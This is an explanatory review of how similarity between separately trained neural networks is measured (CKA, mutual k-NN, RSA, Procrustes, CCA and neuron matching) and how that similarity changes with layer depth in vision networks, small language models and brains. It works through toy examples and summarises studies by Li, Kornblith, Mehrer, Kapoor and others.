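# How the similarity between neural networks changes with layer depth

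## How two networks are compared layer by layer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the outputs suit a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The connections start at random values, so two networks trained on the same task and data end up with different connections, though their internal workings may still be similar. To study this, researchers usually give both networks the same inputs and score how similar their activations are, layer by layer.

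When the scores are plotted against depth (a layer's position between input and output), the curve for networks that process images usually starts high near the input and then falls. Among the published curves for language models, some start high, some stay flat, some peak in the middle, and some drop near the end. These differences come partly from the networks and partly from how the scores are calculated.

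### From neurons to similarities between inputs

In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as a matrix of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. An image network often produces a grid of activations for each input, which researchers flatten into one row. A language model produces a separate set of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to choose how to reduce them to one row. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, keep only the activations for the last token of each text, while Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, average over all the tokens.

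Take two invented layers, X from one network and Y from another, with two neurons each and four inputs, A to D:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Every column averages zero. Real activations rarely do, and for most measures the first step is to subtract each column's mean.

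The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so comparing neurons with the same number can miss similarities between layers. Neuron 1 of X and neuron 2 of Y are identical, since each separates D from everything else. But comparing neuron 1 with neuron 1 and neuron 2 with neuron 2 gives correlations of exactly zero, which suggests that the layers are unrelated. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling the units of a layer, along with their outgoing connections, produces an equivalent network. Layers in different networks also often differ in width, so some neurons have no partner with the same number.

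One way around this is to compare inputs instead of neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) first measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two sets of similarities. Neuroscientists were already doing much the same with brains. *Representational geometry* explains that matching single neurons in a brain to the units of a computer model is difficult and generally takes a separate experimental data set.

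The simplest similarity between two inputs is the dot product: multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up. For A and B in layer X this gives 2×2 + 2×1 = 6. The complete set for both layers is:

| Pair | AA | BB | CC | DD | AB | AC | BC | AD | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 | 13 | 36 | 6 | −2 | 1 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Y | 5 | 13 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 6 | −2 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

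Each row of this table can be written out as a 4×4 similarity matrix. The matrix is the same size however many neurons the layer has, and reordering the neurons or rotating the whole cloud of points doesn't change it.

### CKA and nearest neighbours on the same four inputs

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, scores how well two such matrices agree. Call them K and L. With centred columns and dot products, the linear version is

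CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues also write it directly in terms of the activations, as ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both forms give the same number, between 0 and 1.

For the toy layers, the four diagonal products are 8×5, 5×13, 13×8 and 36×36, which add up to 1,505. The six off-diagonal products add up to 424, and each occurs twice, so they contribute 848. The numerator is therefore 2,353. The squared entries of K sum to 2,500, and so do those of L, so the denominator is √(2,500 × 2,500) = 2,500. CKA is 2,353 / 2,500, or about 0.94.

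Mutual k-NN starts from a narrower question: which inputs lie closest to which? For each input one lists its k nearest neighbours in each layer, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by k, and averages over the inputs. With k = 1 and ordinary straight-line distance:

| Input | Nearest in X | Nearest in Y | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 0 |
| B | A | A | 1 |
| C | B | A | 0 |
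| D | B | A | 0 |

The score is 0.25, for the same two layers that CKA puts at 0.94.

Both numbers are correct. Input D lies far from the other three in both layers, and the products that involve D supply 2,160 of the 2,353 in the CKA numerator. Whether A sits next to B or C therefore has little effect on CKA, but it almost entirely determines the mutual k-NN score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that mutual k-NN measures which inputs are neighbours but does not constrain their distances. The order of the neighbours within the list does not affect the score either.

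Huh and colleagues chose mutual k-NN after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They reasoned that the exact similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. However, the mutual k-NN score depends on k, which the user has to choose. In the toy example, k = 2 raises the score to 0.875, and k = 3 makes it exactly 1 because each input then has all the others as neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score on real data also converges to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole collection.

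### The other measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a matrix for each layer of the dissimilarities between its representations of different inputs, then correlates the two matrices. Dissimilarity and correlation can each be measured in several ways. A common pairing is straight-line distance with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. For X and Y, this gives a correlation of 0.66.

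A second family of measures uses a mapping to align the neurons of one network with those of the other. These measures differ in how flexible the mapping can be.

One-to-one neuron matching is the strictest of these methods. Li and colleagues correlate every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. In the toy example, the best pairing matches X's neuron 1 with Y's neuron 2 (correlation 1) and X's neuron 2 with Y's neuron 1 (correlation −0.5), for an average of 0.25. Strict pairing can understate agreement. In Li and colleagues' hypothetical example, one network uses six neurons to describe faces and another uses five, so the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated neuron. They therefore also tried a looser version in which several neurons may share one partner. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends one-to-one matching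 to layers of unequal width.

The Procrustes score permits any rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, set out the geometry, in which the best rotation has an exact solution. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes the Procrustes distance as what is left between two representations once rotations and reflections are gone, and gives a second version, based on angles, that does not depend on overall scale. The cosine of that angle serves as a similarity score:

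Procrustes score = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. Here that is (48 + 7) / 62, or 0.89.

Linear regression can be used to compare two layers by predicting each neuron in one layer from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. The score, R², is the share of variance that the predictions capture, and it is 0.83 for the toy layers. It generally depends on which layer is used to predict the other.

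Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) transforms both layers. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate best, then repeatedly finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. X and Y have canonical correlations of 1 and 0.5, so the average is 0.75. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a cleaning step before CCA. It finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, keeps enough of them to cover about 99 per cent of the variance, and discards the rest as mostly noise. In one image network, 25 directions chosen this way from a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the accuracy of all 512, which suggests that a few directions carry most of the useful information. The cleaning step removes nothing from the toy layers, because even the weaker direction carries 23 per cent of the variance.

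| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | X against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, overall scaling | 0.94 |
| Procrustes score | rotation, reflection, overall scaling | 0.89 |
| Linear regression | the same, plus any invertible linear change to the predicting layer | 0.83 |
| CCA | any invertible linear change to either layer | 0.75 |
| SVCCA | rotation, reflection, overall scaling; other linear changes only if the same directions survive the cleaning | 0.75 |
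| RSA (distances, rank correlation) | rotation, reflection, overall scaling, any stretching that keeps the distances in order | 0.66 |
| One-to-one matching | reordering and rescaling of neurons | 0.25 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 1) | anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 0.25 |

These numbers are on different scales, so 0.94 on one row does not mean more agreement than 0.66 on another. Readers can instead compare how each measure changes from layer to layer.

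Researchers disagree about which changes to a layer's representation a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that no invertible linear change could alter. There is a good argument for this, since the next layer's weights can undo any such change and leave the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues object on two grounds. First, once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure with this property gives every full-rank representation the same score, and many image networks have layers that wide. Second, linear changes do not all have the same effect on training. Networks that start from different random values still develop similar large directions of variation, and a score that ignores the size of directions misses this similarity. CKA takes size into account because it amounts to a form of CCA that weights each direction by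 its variance. This is why the toy layers' perfect agreement on their larger direction outweighs their poor agreement on the smaller one.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different starting values. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the highest-scoring layer in another copy was the one at the same position. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, 9.9 per cent with SVCCA and 1.4 per cent with plain averaged CCA. All the measures passed the test on Transformers, the design behind modern language models. The test assumes that layers at the same position should match. That is reasonable for networks of identical design, but it makes the result evidence about the measures more than about the networks.

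### From a layer-pair matrix to a depth profile

The layer-pair matrix is a table of similarity scores between every layer of one network and every layer of another. Wolfram and Schein call it an affinity matrix. A depth profile is a curve drawn from this table, and there is more than one way to draw it.

When two networks have the same design, the natural choice is to compare layers at the same position, such as layer 1 with layer 1 and layer 2 with layer 2. In an early comparison of this kind, Li and colleagues matched neurons between image networks that differed only in their random initialization. They found the highest agreement in the first convolutional layer and the lowest in the fourth. When networks have different numbers of layers, researchers instead match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network. Layer 16 of 32 then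 corresponds to layer 40 of 80.

The alternative is to let each layer of one network find its best match anywhere in the other. Suppose network P has three layers, network Q has six, and their scores are these invented ones:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

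Matching layers by relative depth pairs P1 with Q2, P2 with Q4 and P3 with Q6, and gives similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Matching each layer of P to its most similar layer in Q gives 0.8 for all three. The same table therefore supports both "similarity falls with depth" and "similarity does not change with depth". Scores at matched relative depth reflect both how alike the networks are and whether their similar layers occur at the same relative depth. Best-match scores do not depend on where the similar layers occur, but they do depend on which network's layers are being matched. Starting from Q's layers, the best matches are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so similarity drops at the last layer.

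Similar layers in two real models can sit at different relative depths. Wolfram and Schein describe a news text for which layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours. The models have 32 and 42 layers, so those two layers sit at relative depths of about 0.31 and 0.48, and matching strictly by relative depth would not have paired them. This is only one text, and across the 24 language models they compared, the best-matching layers were never far from proportional positions. Their statistical test also allows for some deviation. It checks whether scores are higher on average inside a diagonal band than outside it, and the band is wider the more the two models differ in number of layers.

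Some studies reduce each pair of models to one score, which discards the information about depth. Huh and colleagues, who compare vision models with language models, keep only the highest score across all pairs of layers because they can't know in advance which layers will agree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this maximum tends to rise with the number of layer pairs searched, even when the representations are unrelated.

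Interpreting a profile also requires controls, and three recur in the literature. The shuffled baseline is the score after randomly reordering the inputs in one of the two representations, which pairs input A in one network with, say, input C in the other. The untrained baseline is the score between networks of the same designs that still have their random starting weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) regresses out input similarity by subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the raw inputs' similarity matrix K⁰ from each layer's similarity matrix K, then compares the remainders, K − αK⁰.

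### Four explanations for the shape

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for where a profile rises or falls, and more than one may apply to the same profile.

One possible explanation for similarity between networks is that training leads most of them to learn the same basic detectors in their early layers and different features in later ones. Huh and colleagues point to the edge-like filters found in the early layers of many image networks and in biological vision. If so, similarity should start high, fall with depth, and depend on training.

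Two networks may also match because they process text in the same stages. Wolfram and Schein, drawing on earlier work, suggest that language models first parse the text and resolve its grammar, then do more abstract work in the middle layers, and choose the next token towards the end. Networks that go through the same stages in the same order should match well at corresponding depths throughout, and poorly at different depths.

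A third possible reason for networks to be similar is the task they are trained on. Huh and colleagues argue that every training example and every objective rules out some representations, so networks that must do many things well have fewer ways to differ. Their argument is about whole models, but applied to individual layers it suggests that the similarity between networks with the same required outputs should rise towards the final layers and be highest there.

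The last is input-forced similarity, which arises because both networks receive the same inputs. Cui and colleagues observe that two inputs that resemble each other in raw form will probably still do so after a few layers, even in networks with random connections. Like shared features, this produces a similarity profile that starts high and falls with depth. Comparing untrained networks can help distinguish the two explanations, because these networks have learned no features but still receive the same inputs.

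## The view that networks share early features and diverge with depth

Almost any visual task depends on detecting edges and patches of colour, and a small filter can detect only a limited range of patterns, so separately trained image networks are likely to learn similar early features. Deeper layers combine these features into textures, parts and whole objects, and many different combinations will classify the same photographs equally well. Which combinations a network learns depends partly on its random starting weights. The evidence comes mostly from vision, where researchers using measures as different as neuron matching and CKA have found that similarity falls with depth.

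### Matching neurons across copies of one network

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. The researchers counted each channel as one neuron and computed correlations across all the validation images and all positions in the grid.

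In conv1, the best-matched neurons of two copies correlated almost perfectly, but the worst-matched ones had a correlation of only about 0.3, so even the first layer contains some features that one copy learned and the other did not. Matching neurons by mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, left seven of the eight best conv1 pairs unchanged.

A neuron without a good partner might still correspond to a small group of neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights towards zero so that each prediction used only a few neurons. They tried six penalty strengths, from none to very strong.

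| Layer | Neurons with no partner above 0.5 | Lowest prediction error at any setting | Error under the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 |

With the strongest penalty, the map uses almost no neurons, so the last column is roughly the error of a map that predicts nothing. The best map reduces that error by about two thirds in conv1 and by less than a tenth in conv5. In the early layers, a few neurons are enough to predict each neuron, on average 4.7 in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2.

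Both measures show similarity falling from conv1 to conv4. In conv5, partners become somewhat easier to find, but prediction gets slightly worse. The prediction errors for the deeper layers are hard to interpret. In conv5, the map with no penalty did worse (0.484) than the map with the strongest penalty, which suggests that the fitting went wrong. Li and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the poor results from conv3 onwards, and that a better-trained or more powerful map might do better.

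They also clustered the neurons of two copies by correlation. In conv1, one cluster contained both networks' detectors for 135-degree edges, and another contained detectors for 45-degree edges. The two networks often had different numbers of neurons in a cluster. For example, one network had four neurons that responded to green objects and the other had three. Some clusters contained neurons from only one network.

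### The same slope in whole layers

Comparisons of whole layers show a similar pattern. Raghu and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a ResNet, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. Despite their different designs, the networks had noticeably similar lower layers, and the similarity decreased progressively in higher layers.

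The test in which linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time identifies the best match but doesn't measure how close it is. Kornblith and colleagues provide better evidence that similarity declines with depth in other experiments. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and compared them on the test images of both. The early layers were similar whichever dataset the networks were trained on, but the later layers were not, as one would expect if early features are general and later ones are specific to the task. This is a fairly mild test, though, because both datasets consist of tiny photographs of everyday things.

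Similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, and Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the shared early representations require training. However, this comparison can't rule out that the inputs force the similarity, because two untrained layers can resemble each other even if a trained layer differs from them.

They also found that the decline in similarity depends on the width of the network. As they made layers wider, CKA between separately trained copies approached 1, and it did so with fewer channels in the early layers than in the later ones. A narrow network can therefore show a steeper decline than a wide network of the same design. Another experiment compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Their representations were similar overall and differed most at the last convolutional layer.

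Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used representational similarity analysis to measure how similarity declines with depth. They trained ten copies each of two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For each layer, they computed the 499,500 distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images. Their measure, representational consistency, is the squared correlation between two copies' sets of distances.

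Consistency was high in the first layer and fell to 44 per cent in All-CNN-C, a nine-layer network, and to 71 per cent in the other design, All-CNN-7. These figures are squared correlations, so the fall looks steeper than it would in most studies, which report unsquared correlations (here about 0.66 and 0.84). Changing the seed still had a large effect, comparable to that of training on a completely separate set of images from the same categories. The decline also appeared with four other distance measures, although ordinary straight-line distance gave the smallest differences.

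Consistency between ten copies of AlexNet fell to its lowest point, 62 per cent, at the first fully connected layer, then rose to 84 per cent in the penultimate layer, where the demands of the task may make the networks more similar again.

### What the deep layers disagree about

A classifier is trained to separate cats from trucks, but its training does not specify how to arrange the individual cats relative to one another. Mehrer and colleagues suspected that networks disagreed because of this freedom. They averaged the activations for each of the ten categories and compared only the distances between these averages. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 88 per cent for the averages, against 44 per cent for individual images. Averages over randomly chosen groups of images were less consistent than averages over real categories, so averaging alone does not explain the difference.

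For distances between images of the same category, consistency fell with depth about as much as it had for all images together. Likewise, the invented layers X and Y agree about D but not about A, B and C.

Similarity between the networks stayed comparatively high and nearly level across layers when measured on category averages, but fell with depth when measured on individual images. This limits the claim that networks diverge with depth, since the broad arrangement of the categories is still similar in the deep layers of these classifiers.

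The size of the decline also depends on the training method. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Switching off 60 per cent of them raised consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 44 to about 65 per cent. Applying dropout during testing as well, and averaging the distances over ten samples, raised it to about 68 per cent. Mehrer and colleagues think part of the reason is that dropout packs images more tightly around their category averages, on which the copies already agree. At 80 per cent dropout, the averages became less consistent and overall consistency fell again.

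### How much do two networks share at all?

The strongest challenge to the idea of shared features came from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They tested whether groups of neurons in two networks carry the same information, representing each neuron as the vector of its activations over all inputs. A set of neurons from one network's layer matches a set from the other's if every neuron in either set is within a tolerance of some weighted sum of the neurons in the opposite set. The tolerance is a fraction ε of the length of that neuron's vector.

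To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers, deletes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats until there are no more to delete. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

In the toy example, X's neuron 1 and Y's neuron 2 are identical, so they match at any tolerance. The best prediction of X's neuron 2 from layer Y captures only a quarter of its variance, which leaves a relative distance of √0.75, or about 0.87. The same is true of Y's neuron 1 predicted from layer X. At any tolerance below 0.87, only the identical pair matches, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

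Wang and colleagues applied the method to ResNets and to VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional designs. They trained five copies of each network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, almost zero in the deeper networks. Scores were higher near the input and sometimes near the output. Even there, they found few small groups of neurons that matched, so the agreement did not extend to individual features. They attribute the similarity near the input to the shared data and the small number of dimensions. If so, little of that similarity comes from the networks learning the same things.

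Kornblith and colleagues replied that CKA consistently identifies corresponding layers where earlier methods had suggested little similarity. They also found that two networks mostly share the directions along which activations vary most, and that there are far fewer of these directions than neurons.

This can explain how both results hold at once. Suppose every neuron in two layers has 80 per cent of its variance in directions the other layer shares and 20 per cent in directions the other layer lacks. Linear regression would give a score of 0.8. But each neuron is a relative distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, from the other layer's best reconstruction of it. At a tolerance of 0.4, every neuron fails to match and the match score is zero. Subspace matching applies a strict pass-or-fail test to each neuron. CKA gives most weight to the large directions, so it can be high even when much of the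 finer detail differs.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. Their scores are consistent with similarity that starts high and then falls, but they also show that the middle layers of two networks can look nearly unrelated under one reasonable definition of similarity.

### A broader audit

Most of these studies used a few small networks and one main measure. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested more widely whether similarity falls with depth. For their main comparison, they trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks on ImageNet from different seeds, and they then repeated the work on CIFAR-100. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

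They aligned each pair of layers with linear regression, Procrustes and one-to-one neuron matching, whose result they call the permutation score. In each case their score is the correlation between the mapped activations of one network and the actual activations of the other, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation. (This makes their Procrustes score a correlation, so its values are not directly comparable with the 0.89 for layers X and Y.)

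Alignment was highest in the earliest layers and fell gradually with depth in all four designs and with all three measures. The paper describes the deeper layers as still significantly aligned, with scores above 0.5. The highest permutation scores were between 0.72 and 0.80 and the lowest were between 0.20 and 0.29, so that description can't apply to every measure. Replacing ordinary correlation with rank correlation, to guard against a few extreme activations, gave nearly identical curves.

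Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes. If two layers differed mainly by stretching or shearing, linear regression would score clearly higher because it is less constrained. The small gap suggests that where the layers agree, one is close to a rotated copy of the other.

The agreement also extends to single neurons. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network's activations and recomputed the permutation score. A rotation preserves all distances between inputs but mixes the neurons. In VGG19, the original scores were 42 to 90 per cent higher than the rotated ones, depending on the layer. Individual neurons in separately trained networks therefore tend to respond to similar features, as Li and colleagues had found for part of each AlexNet layer.

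Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this is because these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. Most rotations would make some activations negative again, so the only rotations that keep all possible outputs nonnegative are reorderings of the neurons.

Between networks of different designs, layers at similar depths matched best, under both Procrustes and a version of neuron matching for layers of unequal width. A shift of similar layers to different positions therefore does not fully explain the decline in similarity with depth.

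### What training adds

Kapoor and colleagues also measured alignment between untrained networks of the same designs. Training raised the mean Procrustes score by 145 per cent in the first half of the network and by 494 per cent in the second. These percentages depend heavily on the untrained scores, so the larger increase in the second half does not by itself show that training has most of its effect in the deep layers.

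An increase of 145 per cent multiplies a score by 2.45, and an increase of 494 per cent multiplies it by 5.94. Suppose that the trained scores averaged 0.80 in the first half and 0.55 in the second:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (invented) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Untrained (implied) | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Absolute gain | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Percentage gain | 145% | 494% |

With these numbers, the absolute gains of the two halves are almost equal. In general, the second half has the larger absolute gain only if its trained score is at least 71 per cent of the first half's.

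Whatever the trained scores were, the percentages imply that the ratio of first-half to second-half alignment was about 2.4 times as large before training as after it. In relative terms, alignment falls more steeply with depth in the untrained networks, and training flattens the decline. Training makes the deep layers much more alike than they were at random initialization, though still less alike than the early ones. This does not fit a simple account in which networks start out alike and learning drives their deep layers apart.

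Kapoor and colleagues report that the early convolutional layers changed little with training, and that their alignment fell in some cases. This is compatible with the 145 per cent average, because the first half of a 50-layer network includes many layers beyond the first few. But it fits poorly with the shared-features view, which attributes the high similarity of early layers to learning. Their explanation is that early layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even before training, so a simple map can already align them.

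### When the agreement appears

The order in which layers learn seems at first to support the shared-features view. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with the final state of every layer in the same network. In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layers nearer the input generally reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception. They saw the same order in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

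A method called Freeze Training applies this finding. It stops updating each layer after a set fraction of training, so in a ten-layer network, for example, layer 3 stops changing after 30 per cent of the training time. This saved computation and, over ten runs, appeared to improve accuracy on new images, which suggests that the lower layers can stop training early without harming the result.

This experiment doesn't directly measure similarity between networks, because a layer that settles early in one network may settle into a different form in another. Kapoor and colleagues compared different networks after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Most of the eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The earliest layers were already aligned, so their alignment barely changed, while in the later layers nearly all the increase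 came right away. Comparing partly trained networks with fully trained ones gave the same result.

The researchers conclude that shared input statistics, network design and early learning dynamics drive alignment more than the final solution to the task. They support this with a second experiment using Momentum Contrast, a training method that uses no labels. Two ResNet50 networks trained this way also aligned most in the early layers and gained most of their alignment in the first epoch, so neither result requires category labels.

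But in the first epoch on ImageNet, a network sees more than a million photographs, and it can learn a great deal about the task while still being far from its best accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish when within the epoch the alignment arises, and that their measures might miss later changes that matter for the task.

What happens after the first epoch is less clear. In the audit, alignment levelled off, with slight declines in some of the CIFAR-100 networks. Mehrer and colleagues found a clearer decline. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency between copies was high after one epoch, then decreased as accuracy improved (the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.91). The representations became relatively stable after about 50 of the 350 epochs, with each copy staying on its own trajectory. If both results are right, deep layers quickly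 become more similar across networks at the start of training, and later training either preserves that similarity or reduces it somewhat.

### Images unlike the training set

If early layers hold general features, the early layers of different networks should also align on unfamiliar images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 altered data sets, including sketches, silhouettes, false-colour and rotated photographs, images with added noise, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Alignment in the early layers was about the same as on ordinary photographs, but it was lower in the later layers, so alignment fell more steeply with depth.

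Across the 17 sets, the more accurately the networks classified a set, the more similar their deep layers were on it. This relationship was almost absent in the first layers and grew stronger with depth. Part of it may be unavoidable, because two networks that classify most images correctly must separate them into the same categories, which makes the layers close to the output more similar.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the stability of the early layers to universal edge and texture detectors. Similarity forced by the input would explain it equally well, since two nearly linear functions of the pixels could stay aligned on a sketch as easily as on a photograph. The drop in similarity in the later layers is more informative, because it suggests that part of their agreement on ordinary photographs is specific to the kind of images the networks trained on.

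### One position per channel

In their audit, Kapoor and colleagues kept only the centre position of each channel, because aligning the complete grids of a convolutional layer takes a lot of computation, part of which grows with the cube of the number of activations. They recognise that using only the centre could understate alignment if one network's features are slightly shifted relative to the other's, although earlier work had found that the best shift is usually close to zero. When they used a randomly chosen position instead, the curves hardly changed.

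That check addresses the choice of position, but not the size of the image patch that each position depends on, which is small in early layers and much larger in deep ones. In the first layer of a VGG network, each activation is computed from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Two networks have few ways to differ in describing 27 numbers, so the early layers may score higher partly because the comparison is simpler.

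The shortcut can't fully explain the decline, because Mehrer and colleagues used all the activations in each layer and still found that consistency fell with depth. But their score is on a different scale, so it doesn't show how much of the decline in the audit comes from the growing patches.

### Transformers, brains and language models

Kapoor and colleagues extended the audit to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. They compared only the class token, an extra vector that collects information from all the patches. Alignment again fell with depth and mostly stabilised after the first epoch. But rotating the activations made no significant difference to the permutation score, so separately trained transformers apparently do not represent the same features in the same individual neurons. The researchers suggest this is because transformers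 use a smoother function than ReLU, which leaves the activations freer to rotate.

They found a similar decline in human brains. They compared scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, looking at visual areas from V1, an early stage of visual processing, to the high-level ventral stream, further along the pathway. Agreement between people fell along this path, after correction for noise in the scans. Unlike in the artificial networks, linear regression aligned two brains considerably better than Procrustes did. Differences in anatomy, or in how the researchers drew each area's boundaries, may account for some of this.

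The researchers also compared language models, using sentences from a standard dataset for measuring similarity of meaning. Between copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed, alignment stayed high across all layers instead of falling with depth. Layers at similar depths matched best, both between these copies and between Pythia-160m and the smaller Pythia-70m.

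The timing was more like that of the vision networks. Alignment in the first, middle and last layers peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training text and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the models kept getting better at predicting the next token up to 300 billion tokens. These are small models from a single family, so they can't establish how alignment changes with depth in language models generally. But they do show that alignment doesn't necessarily fall steeply with depth when two networks are trained from different random starting points.

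## The view that shared inputs force the similarity near the input

Separately trained networks could learn similar edge detectors in their first layers because their input images are similar, with little influence from the task. A first-layer filter only computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, so the statistics of those patches may determine most of what it learns. If so, two networks trained on similar images should have similar early layers even when their tasks are unrelated or meaningless.

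Cui and colleagues observed that similarities between raw inputs can persist through the first few layers, even in untrained networks. Training on images with the same statistics may also lead different networks to learn the same filters. The best evidence for this second effect comes from image networks trained on meaningless labels.

### Filters measured against image patches

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) compare first layers by their sensitivity to the patterns found in image patches. They cut the training images into patches the size of a filter, often 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and compute the principal components, which are the directions along which the patches vary, ordered from most variance to least. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the components run roughly from low spatial frequency (smooth shades)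 to high (fine alternating patterns).

A filter has as many numbers as a patch, so its dot product with a component shows how strongly it responds to that pattern. For K filters w₁ to w_K and a component uᵢ, the energy eᵢ is given by

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

The energy profile lists these values for all the components. The similarity between the first layers of two networks is the correlation between their profiles. Reordering, rescaling or rotating the filters doesn't change this correlation.

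Chowers and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Most of their comparisons used VGG11:

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Two first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
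| True labels and starting weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random labels and starting weights | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

When photographs are labelled at random, a network can only memorise the labels, and no filter is better than another for recognising the categories. The first layer still ends up with nearly the same profile as in a network that learns to recognise real objects, and in both networks its weights have moved far from their starting values.

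Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the layers above it. In deep VGG networks this made almost no difference to loss or accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the later layers compensated. The difference was larger in shallower networks. A deep network can therefore perform well without the usual first-layer profile, which makes it hard to argue that the profile arises because it is useful.

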